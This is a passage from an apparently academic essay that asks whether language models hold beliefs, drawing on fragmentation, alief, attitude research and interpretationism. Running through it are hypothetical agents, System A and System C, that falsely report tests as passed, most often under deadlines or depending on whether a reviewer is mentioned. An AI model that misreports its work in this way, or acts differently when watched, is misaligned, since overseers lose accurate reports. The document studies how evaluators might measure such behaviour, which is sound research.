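In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) make the bolder claim that people's beliefs are divided into fragments, which are separate stores of information that the mind can open independently. On their account, the mind automatically removes contradictions within a store but not between stores. New information normally goes only into the store that is open, and several stores can hold copies of the same belief.

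Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw part of their evidence from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, experimenters ring the bell without food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again. Similar experiments on people have similar results. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the dog put the second room's lesson in a new store and left the old one unchanged.

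In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. They read in the fifth that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and in the sixth that this was wrong. Ten minutes later, 90% of these readers still referred to the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire, such as why it was so intense. Over 90% also remembered the correction.

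These results count against a single set of beliefs that the mind updates all at once. They are weaker evidence for separate stores, because a single store that the mind searches badly could produce the same behaviour. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit they have "absolutely no idea" how to tell poor searching from poor organisation.

An evaluator who has only behavioural data should therefore use the functional version and say that the rule guides System A more reliably when it gives advice than when it reports under a deadline. The claim that System A keeps two records of the rule needs evidence from inside the model. For example, researchers might alter whatever represents the rule when System A gives advice and find that its reports under a deadline stay the same.

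### Alief

Tamar Gendler explains some conflicts without attributing a second belief to the person. A tourist on a glass walkway high above a canyon believes that it will hold her, but she trembles and wants to get off. Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an alief, an automatic, associative response that can conflict with what a person believes. In another of her cases, a traveller borrows money from a friend because she knows she has left her wallet at home, and then reaches for the wallet to put the money in.

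Mandelbaum objected that if an alief has content about the world, such as "this is dangerous", it is hard to distinguish from states psychologists already recognise, such as beliefs. If it is only a chain of associations, he argued, it can't explain all the behaviour Gendler wants it to explain. Neil Levy took a middle position on implicit bias, arguing that the states behind it have content that can be true or false, but respond to evidence and take part in reasoning too patchily to be beliefs.

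Training can reduce a person's implicit bias, but the bias tends to return after a short time. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who think such biases are probably beliefs, suggest that the training changes one copy of the belief and leaves the others alone. On Gendler's view, the bias is a habit, and brief training may be too weak to change it for long.

System A's false reports don't look much like trembling, because a false report makes sense as a means of getting the job marked as finished. Trembling isn't a means to anything, and Elga and Rayo accept that access tables may not suit responses of that kind. The stereotyped word pairs that language models produce are a more natural candidate for something like alief, although we can't tell from the pairs alone whether an association or a belief produced them.

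### What each account predicts

These accounts are easiest to tell apart when something changes. The table compares them with in-between belief, such as Juliet's, and with an ordinary change of mind.

| Account | Someone points out the conflict | The context changes | New evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-between belief | No fixed prediction | Behaviour follows the known profile | No fixed prediction |
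| Fragmentation | Both pieces of information become active together, and one should give way | Behaviour switches, and switches back when the old context returns | Behaviour changes in some contexts and not in others |
| Alief | The believer agrees at once, but the response continues | The response comes and goes with its trigger, while the stated belief stays the same | The belief changes quickly and the response slowly, if at all |
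| Change of mind | The believer says that the old view was wrong | The new view holds in every context | Further evidence can change the view again, in every context |

The first prediction for fragmentation comes from Merge, a principle that Bendaña and Mandelbaum call speculative. Under Merge, when two stores with contradictory contents are active together, the mind combines them and either deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere. Elga and Rayo's table doesn't include this principle, though they do hold that rational people often need to reason in ways that make their beliefs more unified.

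A change of mind can't explain why System A behaves differently across settings. Each run starts from the same weights with a fresh context window, so nothing it concludes in one setting carries over to the next. This also affects how we should interpret a test of Merge. When a person accepts a correction but relapses the next week, the correction may not have reached all of her beliefs. A relapse by System A in a new conversation is little evidence of this, because its weights haven't changed. The evaluator has to look for lasting effects within the same conversation.

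After a false report, for instance, the evaluator could point out that the report breaks System A's own rule, then set another task with a deadline and a different broken tool. If System A then reports accurately, that fits fragmentation. If it agrees that it was wrong but files another false report, that looks more like alief, or a strong desire to finish. But the criticism also shows System A that someone is reading its reports, and in its ordinary work the mere mention of a reviewer is associated with a rate of 95. In a second group of runs, the evaluator should therefore mention a reviewer but not the conflict.

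Existing studies don't clearly separate fragmentation from alief. In *Could you be wrong*, ChatGPT produced biased word pairs and immediately disapproved of them, which fits both explanations. Asking it for another word list later in the same conversation would have helped to tell them apart. In Mahajan and colleagues' study, reminding models of their own ranking of values rarely helped. This counts somewhat against the idea that the models had merely lost access to their principles, though the reminders may have failed because such a ranking is hard to apply.

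### Facts that depend on the question

Language models can resemble Jack. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a "reversal curse", in which models that had learned a fact in one direction often failed to recall it in the other. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Models could make the reverse inference when the fact was in the context window. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text. The failures were gaps in access rather than contradictions, because failing to name someone's child is not the same as denying that the person is the parent.

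Differences between a model's answers in different languages come closer to a conflict. Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza reported in 2023 that larger models answered more factual questions correctly in most languages but weren't more consistent across languages. A model that regularly gives one answer in English and a different one in Dutch would be much like the witness, but a single mismatch could just be a guess in the language it knows less well. Languages also aren't completely separate inside a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses some of the same features across languages.

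Researchers at Anthropic have examined that model's internals to see how recalling a fact differs from judging a statement true. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked it to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare the result with "yellow", but found no clear evidence that it did.

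Instead, the judgement depended on attention heads, each of which computes a score for how much one token should draw on another. Leaving out some constant and error terms, the score is

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the strength of feature *i* on the first token, *b*<sub>*j*</sub> is the strength of feature *j* on the second, and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is how strongly the head links the two features. In one group of heads, "yellow" and "banana" together raised the score and led towards "yes". In another group they lowered it, and "red" and "banana" raised it and led towards "no".

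When the researchers weakened the "yellow" feature feeding into these heads and added "red", the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads helped the model check that 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without first working out the sum. Kamath and colleagues compare this to a person who sees, without multiplying, that 24 × 4 can't be 1,023,331.

MIT Technology Review reported the finding in early 2026. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* summarises that article and adds that the two mechanisms "aren't connected to each other". That claim goes further than the research, which reports distinct mechanisms on a few short prompts and leaves open how general they are. Anthropic warned that its earlier tracing method captured only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

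Two mechanisms can still agree, and in these examples the model answered correctly. The experiment shows how a model could say that bananas are yellow and then reject the statement that they are, but it doesn't include a case of this. People probably also use different processes for recalling and recognising. Egan imagines Lucille, who can't name the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl.

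Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, draws a stronger conclusion. If page 5 of a book says that pizza is the best food and page 17 says that pasta is, he thinks it makes no sense to ask what the book really believes. He may be right about language models, but their lack of a central authority isn't enough to show it. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, people lack one too, and they still have beliefs. Unlike a book, a model can also sometimes correct its own contradictions once both conflicting statements are in its context window.

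### Can fragments fit any data?

Several critics, including Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, worry that fragmentation explains behaviour too easily. If a theorist may add a new fragment whenever behaviour changes, some set of fragments will fit any behaviour. Egan agrees that there should be some possible behaviour that it would be wrong to explain by beliefs. He calls the question of which limits to set open and urgent.

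Bendaña and Mandelbaum answer that fragments must match how the mind actually stores information. Elga and Rayo instead ask for enough conditions to account for most of what a person does, but few enough to give a systematic description. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how many conditions to use.

System A's table has the fault that the critics describe, because with one row for each of the five settings it would have fitted any five counts equally well. The data could contradict a coarser table. If one row covered all of System A's own work, the best single estimate would be 220 accurate reports in 300, or 73%. The actual figures of 95, 80 and 45 are much too far apart to fit a single rate, so the data rule this table out.

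Two better tables divide System A's own work differently. The first separates reviewed work from unreviewed work, and divides only the unreviewed work by whether there is a deadline and a broken tool. The second separates work with a deadline and a broken tool from ordinary work, and divides only the ordinary work by whether there is a reviewer. Both tables fit the existing counts exactly if nobody mentioned a reviewer in the deadline trials. If System A has a deadline, a broken tool and a reviewer, which nobody has tried, the first table predicts about 95 accurate reports in 100 and the second about 45. An evaluator who records both predictions before running these trials can test whether either is right, and a result near 70 would count against both.

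The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks fragmentation is a promising account of people who fail to put together what they know, but calls it "still a crude simplification". A result near 70 would be a reason to agree with him about System A, because it would suggest that oversight and pressure each shift the system's behaviour by degrees. If so, it would be wrong to describe the system as having a handful of separate maps.

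## How do psychologists describe people whose words and actions diverge?

Social psychologists have compared people's words with their actions since the 1930s, mostly by studying attitudes. *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines an attitude as how positively or negatively someone views something, so it is closer to a value than to a belief. The research is still useful for System A because psychologists have also had to decide whether one underlying tendency can lead someone to affirm a principle and then act against it.

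### LaPiere's journey

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was common, and he expected many businesses to turn them away. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused them. About six months later LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, 118 (92%) said no.

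His 1934 article became the standard example of people saying one thing and doing another, but the comparison has several flaws. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. Almost half of the businesses never answered. The letter asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff met two particular guests with a white American companion. And nearly every business served the couple, so service varied too little for the study to show whether less prejudiced staff were more welcoming.

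*Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that later readers also misunderstood what LaPiere was comparing. He took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, so he considered the letters a poor measure of the staff's real attitudes. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) adds that researchers infer attitudes only from behaviour. If answering a letter is also behaviour, LaPiere found a difference between two kinds of behaviour. A dispositionalist would describe System A's table the same way.

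*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 study with a similar result. Bed-and-breakfast owners declined or ignored a man's emailed request for a honeymoon booking more often if his partner was also a man. When the researchers phoned a different group of owners, all accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation.

A 1937 study by Stephen Corey is closer to System A's situation. Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester and then let them score their own tests. He found almost no correlation between their attitudes and how much they cheated.

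By the late 1960s, researchers had reported at least 45 studies comparing people's stated attitudes with their actions. Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence in 1969 and found that correlations between the two rarely exceeded 0.30 and were often close to zero. A correlation of 0.30 means that attitudes account for only 9% of the variation in behaviour (0.30² = 0.09). Wicker concluded that there was little evidence of stable attitudes that influence both what people say and what they do.

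### Matching the question to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein thought that many of these studies had made an unfair comparison. Researchers measured a general attitude, for example towards black Americans, and then observed a single act, such as whether a white student would pose for a photograph with a black student. A single act depends on many things besides a general attitude. For example, two people may be equally devoted to their church, but one gives money while the other gives time.

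Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described attitudes and acts by four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. They found strong relations between attitudes and acts only when the two matched in at least the action and the target. Ajzen and colleagues cite a later analysis of eight studies that varied only this match. Attitudes towards the specific act correlated with it at 0.54, and general attitudes at only 0.13.

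Researchers who want to study a general attitude can count many acts instead of one. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen measured people's attitudes to religion and asked them which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. The attitudes usually predicted single behaviours poorly, but their correlations with the total number performed were between 0.61 and 0.71.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose *n* equally variable acts each correlate with an attitude at *r*, and any two of the acts correlate with each other at *c*. The correlation between the attitude and the total is then

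*nr* / √[*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*].

If *r* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.08, the attitude has a correlation of 0.20 with one act, 0.48 with the total of ten acts and 0.67 with the total of a hundred. Circumstances that affect only one act tend to cancel out in the total, while the influence of the attitude accumulates. The acts also have to represent the whole subject, since a hundred ways of donating money would still be a narrow measure of religious devotion.

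A weakness of the 1974 result is that people reported their own behaviour. Someone who wants to seem religious could exaggerate in both parts of the study, which would raise the correlation.

The question "Do you accept the rule?" gives System A no context, whereas the 45 accurate reports come from a very specific one. An evaluator could instead ask what it will report if its test tool breaks just before a deadline. If it answers "not run" and then reports a pass, the mismatch can't be explained by a vague question. Ajzen and colleagues call this kind of mismatch literal inconsistency, and people show it too. In one summary of earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, the average correlation between people's intentions and their behaviour was 0.53.

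### Saying is easier than doing

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell suggested that much apparent inconsistency comes from comparing an easy response with a difficult one. Turning away Chinese guests by letter, for example, is easier than turning them away in person. A strongly prejudiced hotel manager would refuse them both ways, an unprejudiced manager would accept them both ways, and a moderately prejudiced manager would refuse by letter but give in at the front desk. On this account, the moderately prejudiced manager has one attitude, strong enough for the easy refusal but too weak for the hard one.

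Only a manager who welcomed Chinese guests by letter and then turned them away at the desk would be puzzling. System A's disposition favours accurate reporting, so affirming the rule is easier for it than following the rule under pressure. A moderate disposition could therefore produce both the 100 affirmations and the 45 accurate reports. It would be much stranger if System A followed the rule under a deadline but rejected it when asked.

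Some evidence fits Campbell's account. People rarely use condoms, get screened for cancer or exercise if they don't intend to, but between 26% and 57% of those who intend to do these things don't follow through. We would expect this if acting is harder than intending.

A 2004 experiment by Ajzen and two colleagues counts against Campbell's account. They asked people whether they would give money to a scholarship fund, first as a hypothetical question and then with real payments. Campbell's account implies that people who agreed only in the hypothetical case should have had less favourable attitudes to contributing than those who agreed both times, but their attitudes were just as favourable. A defender of Campbell might reply that the attitude questionnaire was also so easy to answer favourably that it couldn't separate moderate supporters from strong ones. Ajzen and colleagues consider the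 question open, but they are confident that Campbell's account can't explain every case.

People who don't do what they said they would often say they forgot, which needn't mean their attitude was weak. Asking them to decide when, where and how they will act makes them much more likely to follow through. Across 94 samples, such plans improved results by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. An evaluator could give System A a similar plan, such as "If the test tool fails, write 'not run'." That plan would be much more specific than the rankings of 16 values that rarely helped models in Mahajan and colleagues' study.

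### Separating strength from difficulty

Campbell proposed measuring attitudes with a Guttman scale, on which anyone who performs a difficult act also performs every easier one. This requirement is too strict for most people and for System A, which would have to keep its rule in every trial of a given setting or in none. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, instead use the Rasch model, which predicts how likely someone is to perform each act.

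If a system complies with a rule with probability *p*, its odds of complying are *p*/(1 − *p*). A rate of 95 in 100 gives odds of 19 to 1. Applied to rule-keeping, the Rasch model is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *θ* − *δ*,

where ln is the natural logarithm, *θ* is the strength of the disposition and *δ* is the difficulty of the situation. If strength and difficulty are equal, the system complies half the time. An extra unit of strength multiplies the odds by about 2.72 in every situation.

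System B is another invented agent with the same rule. The table compares it with System A in the three settings where each does its own work.

| Setting | A complies | B complies | A's log-odds | B's log-odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer mentioned | 95 | 88 | 2.94 | 1.99 | 0.95 |
| No reviewer mentioned | 80 | 60 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Deadline and broken tool | 45 | 22 | −0.20 | −1.27 | 1.07 |

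System A's lead over System B stays close to 1 in log-odds as pressure increases, although it grows from 7 percentage points in the first row to 23 in the last. If System A's strength is 1, System B's is 0 and the difficulties are −1.97, −0.40 and 1.23, the model predicts rates of 95%, 80% and 44% for A and 88%, 60% and 23% for B. So a single disposition that is stronger in A than in B fits all six counts well.

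System A's figures alone couldn't show this, because a strength of 1 and a difficulty of 1.23 predict the same rate as a strength of 3 and a difficulty of 3.23. The counts therefore can't separate a weak disposition in mild conditions from a strong one in harsh conditions. With only one system, some choice of the three difficulties will also fit any three counts between 1 and 99. With two systems, the model has only four free numbers to fit six counts, because one of the two strengths and three difficulties just sets the zero point, so real data could contradict the model.

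Asking a system whether it accepts the rule adds little here. If Systems A and B both say yes 100 times out of 100, the question is too easy to show which has the stronger disposition, just as a teacher couldn't find the best student in a calculus class by asking for 2 + 2.

With one more assumption, the model can also predict how System A would behave in the untested case that combines a deadline, a broken tool and a reviewer. Mentioning a reviewer lowers the difficulty from −0.40 to −1.97. If it lowers the difficulty by the same amount under a deadline, System A should report accurately about 79 times in 100. This is between the 95 and 45 predicted by the two access tables that divided its work into separate contexts. The assumption could be wrong, since a reviewer might matter less when the tool is broken.

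### Is the explanation circular?

Campbell worried that his proposal was circular. If researchers infer a strong attitude from someone's difficult acts, they can't use that attitude to explain the same acts. Kaiser and Wilson answer that researchers should estimate the attitude from one set of responses and use it to predict others.

They did this with survey data from the 1984 US presidential election, in which Ronald Reagan defeated Walter Mondale. They placed each person on a single scale from pro-Mondale to pro-Reagan, based on 44 of that person's reactions to the candidates. Among people who later reported voting for one of the two, always guessing "Reagan" would have been right about 58% of the time. Guesses based on the scale were right 87% of the time.

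But a model with a separate attitude towards each candidate fitted the 44 reactions significantly better. The two attitudes correlated at only −0.44, so many people who liked Reagan didn't especially dislike Mondale. Yet adding the second attitude raised the accuracy of the voting predictions only from 87% to 88%. A single scale can therefore predict one act very well and still be too simple a description of the person. The study also provides little evidence about Campbell's main idea, because Kaiser and Wilson acknowledge that they had no prior expectation about which of the 44 reactions would be harder to express.

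Work on environmental behaviour is more relevant to that idea. Researchers ordered 50 behaviours by difficulty, with recycling paper fairly easy and doing without a car hard, and used each person's overall attitude to predict the probability of each one. Ajzen and colleagues call the results encouraging but want to see them repeated in other areas. They also note that the method doesn't establish whether the underlying quantity is an attitude, a value, an intention or something else. The same caution applies to Systems A and B. Their strengths are latent variables that an evaluator infers from observed responses, and a good fit to those responses doesn't show that either system stores such a quantity.

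### When the order reverses

System C, a third invented agent, complies 60 times in 100 when the prompt mentions a reviewer, 88 times when the prompt doesn't, and 95 times under the deadline with a broken tool. Perhaps it makes its work look finished to impress reviewers.

A single disposition that varies only in strength can't explain these results. The Rasch model lets systems differ in strength but requires each situation to have the same difficulty for every system. Systems A and B are most accurate with a reviewer, while System C is least accurate with one. An evaluator who had seen only System C's rate of 60 with a reviewer, and used the difficulties estimated from A and B, would have predicted rates of 24 without a reviewer and 6 under the deadline.

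Overall compliance rates can also mislead. System C complies in 81% of all its own work and System A in 73% of its own, but a developer who always mentions a reviewer would be much better off with System A.

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality. In 1968 Walter Mischel pointed out that people's behaviour in one situation correlates only weakly with their behaviour in another, even when both are supposed to show the same trait. He and Yuichi Shoda later argued that the way a person's behaviour varies between situations can itself be stable, and described it with "if-then" profiles. A boy's profile might be "if a peer teases him, he shouts; if an adult warns him, he does as he's told".

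They and Jack Wright tested this at a summer camp for children with behavioural problems. Staff recorded what each child did in five kinds of encounter: when a peer teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers measured how far each child departed from what was usual in each kind of encounter, then compared the patterns from two halves of the observations. For some behaviours, especially verbal aggression, each child's pattern tended to be similar in both halves. Two children could be equally aggressive on average and still differ reliably in what provoked them.

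System C's profile would be "if a reviewer is mentioned, it often files a false report; if there is a deadline and a broken tool, it rarely does". To show that the profile is stable, an evaluator would need to find the same pattern in new trials with different tasks. The mention of a reviewer might lead to false reports because it makes System C try to impress, or because it comes in a longer prompt that distracts System C from the rule. Varying the mention and the prompt length separately would help to show which.

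In a series of studies published in 2001, William Fleeson had people describe their current or very recent behaviour several times a day, such as how talkative or organised they had been. People's behaviour varied a great deal from moment to moment, and a typical person acted both introverted and extraverted. But their averages over a week or more were very stable. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of momentary behaviour, with a characteristic average and spread.

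A distribution shows the exceptions that an average hides, but not which situations they occur in. Suppose another system complied 45 times out of 100 with a reviewer, 80 without one and 95 under a deadline. It would have the same distribution of rates as System A but need quite different supervision. The distribution also depends on how often each situation comes up. If 90% of System A's work involves a reviewer and the rest is split equally between the other two settings, it will comply about 92% of the time. If 80% involves a deadline and a broken tool, with the rest split equally, it will comply about 54% of the time. Fleeson sampled situations from people's own lives, whereas System A's evaluator chose to run each setting 100 times.

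### Two stored attitudes, one, or none

If-then profiles and distributions describe variation in behaviour without specifying what someone has stored. In 2000 Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed a more specific explanation called dual attitudes. When people change their minds, the old attitude may survive as an implicit attitude that comes to mind automatically, while the new, explicit attitude takes effort to retrieve. Someone brought up to distrust a group may later come to respect it. She will speak and vote accordingly when she has time to think, but the old distrust may still affect how close she sits to a member of that group.

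Russell Fazio's MODE model explains the divergence with only one stored evaluation. Fazio defines an attitude as a link in memory between a thing and a good or bad evaluation of it. People can retrieve the evaluation deliberately if they have the motivation and the opportunity. Otherwise, it comes to mind only if the link is strong. If the link is weak, the most noticeable features of the situation guide what they do. In one test, Fazio and Carol Williams timed people's answers to questions about Reagan and Mondale several months before the 1984 election. Attitudes predicted votes better among people who had answered quickly.

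The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that an attitude is a trait, like courage, rather than a stored evaluation. It consists of a broad set of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways towards something. Many mental states contribute to these tendencies, including beliefs, emotions and associations, but none of them is the attitude itself. On this view, which resembles Schwitzgebel's account of belief, there is no need to ask which of two conflicting attitudes someone really has.

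Machery supports his view with evidence that different indirect tests, such as word pairing, often agree only weakly about the same person. If these tests all measured one implicit attitude, they should agree more closely. The trait view can explain the disagreement, because each test may depend on a different mixture of the underlying states. But unreliable tests would agree weakly even if they measured a single implicit attitude, so this evidence doesn't settle the question.

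These theories suggest different explanations for System A's false reports. On the dual-attitudes view, it might have an older tendency to report success and a newer commitment to accuracy, with the older tendency guiding its reports when it can't retrieve the newer one. On the trait view, the false reports might have several unrelated causes, so fixing one might leave the others in place. The five counts are compatible with both views.

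### What may not carry over to language models

These theories all make assumptions about people that may be false of language models. Campbell's account relies on difficulties such as effort, expense and embarrassment, which most people in a society share. It is far less clear what makes a situation difficult for System A. Writing "passed" takes it no more effort than writing "not run", although getting a test to run might take many more steps. If "difficult" just means that systems comply less often, calling the deadline difficult doesn't explain System A's false reports. An evaluator could make the claim more informative by varying something measurable, such as how many extra steps an honest result requires, and checking whether compliance falls as the number rises.

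Time pressure also affects people and System A differently. A person with five minutes left has less time to think, so automatic responses should take over, according to the dual-attitudes theory and the MODE model. System A's deadline may be only a sentence in its context window, which doesn't reduce the computation behind each token. That sentence could still change System A's behaviour, since people in its training data often cut corners when they were late. To test whether less thinking produces more false reports, an evaluator would have to limit how much the system can write before it answers, while keeping the mention of a deadline the same.

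Treating several models as if they were separate people is also a problem, because estimates of difficulty are more informative when they come from many independent individuals. Language models often learn from overlapping texts, and a developer may build several of them in similar ways. The models in Huang and colleagues' study, for example, all made very similar choices. Systems A and B might therefore fit the same pattern because of shared training, and a model from another developer might behave more like System C.

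Finally, Fleeson's participants remembered earlier days, whereas System A carries nothing over from one trial to the next. Its 100 trials in each setting are more like 100 copies of one person facing the same moment than one person observed on 100 occasions. Similar results in two batches of trials, perhaps run a week apart, show that the counts are repeatable, but not that System A's behaviour would stay the same through a long conversation or after its developer changed its weights.

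If-then profiles are probably the easiest of these ideas to apply to language models. They don't require the same situations to be difficult for different systems, or any assumption about how many attitudes a system has stored. An evaluator still has to choose which situations to include, and a profile provides no information about situations outside that list.

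## Does attributing a belief predict what a language model will do?

An evaluator who fits a single strength to System A's compliance rates wants to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Interpretationists give prediction a bigger role, because they think having a belief consists in being predictable in the right way.

### Belief as what makes sense of behaviour

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out what a stranger means and believes from the stranger's behaviour alone. He argued that an interpreter has to assume the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, which philosophers call the principle of charity. We can recognise a particular mistake only against a background of beliefs that make sense. If the beliefs we attributed to the stranger were nearly all false or contradictory, we should suspect our interpretation.

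Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, based his account of belief on prediction. Someone playing against a chess computer does well to assume that it wants to win and will make sensible moves, without looking at the program. Wilder, a computer scientist, summarises Dennett's view on his blog as saying that an entity has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as at least somewhat rational, with the beliefs it ought to have given its purposes, information and abilities. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied a similar view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder quote their definition, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well".

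Predictable behaviour isn't enough to justify attributing a belief. In one of Dennett's examples, we could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that. Wilder adds that we can rationalise any behaviour if we attribute strange enough beliefs. We could explain every one of System A's false reports by saying it believes that tests run themselves when nobody is looking. This would fit the counts, but nothing in System A's information supports such a belief. So an interpretationist needs some standard for what a rational agent in System A's position ought to believe.

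A model's producing a meaningful sentence isn't enough to show that the model believes it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that language models, like printing presses, transmit information but can't create new content. They argue that even a model's novel text may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote, although they also raise a separate challenge to the idea. If a model's sentence "a test must run before I report it" could get its meaning this way, evidence that the model believes it has to come from how the model's answers and actions fit together.

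### How much failure can an attribution survive?

No believer is perfectly rational, so a belief attribution can be correct even if some predictions based on it fail. In his 1991 article "Real Patterns", Dennett compared beliefs to a pattern in a grid of black and white dots. If a few dots in a striped picture have flipped at random, "stripes, except at these dots" is still shorter than a list of every dot's colour. He thought a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description, even one with exceptions.

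We can apply this idea to System A. A plain record of whether it kept its rule takes one bit per trial. If it keeps the rule with probability *p*, the best possible code takes an average of

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits per trial. With a reviewer mentioned (*p* = 0.95), 100 results take about 29 bits instead of 100. They take 72 bits with no reviewer and 99 under the deadline. "It believes its rule, with some exceptions" is therefore a good summary of System A's reviewed work, a mediocre one of its unreviewed work and nearly useless under the deadline.

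The calculation doesn't supply a cut-off, and interpretationists haven't agreed on one. The choice of rival descriptions also matters. "It keeps its rule when it expects someone to check" might predict System A better than "it believes its rule", even if both do better than a plain list. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could see different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be nothing further to settle which of them is right.

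### Do decisions fit reported probabilities?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They described a patient to a model and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate context window, they gave the model the same description and asked for a diagnosis, which it could decline to give. Because the windows were separate, the model could not adjust its decision to fit a probability it had just stated, as people may do.

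The researchers didn't assume anything about the model's preferences. A cautious doctor and a bold one can agree that a patient has a 30% chance of being ill and still act differently. Even so, if the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, two conditions should hold.

The first is *sufficiency*, which means that the report contains all the information about the patient's true state that the decision reveals. If *θ* is the true state, *p* the reported probability and *a* the action, then

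Pr(*θ* | *p*, *a*) = Pr(*θ* | *p*).

Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If 30% of both halves turn out to be ill, the decisions give no information about who is ill beyond what the reports give. If 45% of the diagnosed half and only 15% of the other half are ill, the model must have used information in its decisions that its reports left out. Reports can be sufficient without being accurate. If 60% of both halves were ill, the reports would be badly wrong but could still be the model's honest belief.

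The other condition is *monotonicity*. As the reported probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. Let *d*<sub>*a*</sub> be how much more action *a* is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well, and let *q*<sub>*a*</sub>(*p*) be how often the model chooses it when it reports *p*. The index

*m*(*p*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *q*<sub>*a*</sub>(*p*) *d*<sub>*a*</sub>

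should then rise with *p*. For example, set *d* to 1 for diagnosing the condition, 0.5 for declining to decide and 0 for ruling the condition out. A model that chooses these 10%, 20% and 70% of the time at low probabilities has an index of 0.20. If the shares become 60%, 30% and 10% at high probabilities, the index rises to 0.75. Because the researchers don't know the model's real values, they divide the reports into five groups, from low to high, and search for any values of *d* that make the index rise from each group to the next.

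Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the behaviour matches that of some roughly rational decision-maker who holds the reported belief. "Roughly rational" covers agents who usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. Sufficiency alone would show very little, because an agent that reported random numbers and made random decisions would satisfy it.

They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. The heart disease task used hospital records that included heart tracings, and the diabetes task used a large US telephone survey. The tasks on fever and on colic in crying infants used probability models built by a pediatrician.

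All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency. To see how far the reports fell short, the researchers trained a separate program to predict each patient's true state from the model's report, then measured how much its error fell when they also gave it the model's decision. If the reports were sufficient, adding the decision wouldn't reduce the error at all.

| Model | Heart disease | Diabetes | Crying | Fever | Average |
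|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 0.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 0.0% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 0.0% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 14.6% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. That is fair for most of the results in the table but not for heart disease, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out information that accounted for a tenth of the error.

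Monotonicity held up better. The index clearly rose in nine combinations, and six others were consistent with an index that never fell. Only Llama's decisions about fever violated the condition. Llama also had the strongest monotonic pattern, in the crying task, although its reports there left out more than any other model's. A report can evidently shift decisions in the right direction and still be a poor summary of what produces them.

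Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports. The researchers say it is closer to "failing to falsify the belief report", and that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass. The tests can also miss the kind of inconsistency System A shows. Suppose that in every setting, when a test hasn't run, System A gives a probability of 0.02 that it did. Yet it reports a pass for 5% of these tests when a reviewer is mentioned and for 55% under the deadline. Sufficiency can hold if the setting carries no information about whether a test ran, and monotonicity can hold if System A reports more passes when it thinks a test did run. An evaluator who pooled the settings would treat the difference between 5% and 55% as random variation in System A's choices, although that difference is what a developer most needs to know.

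### One number behind sixteen answers

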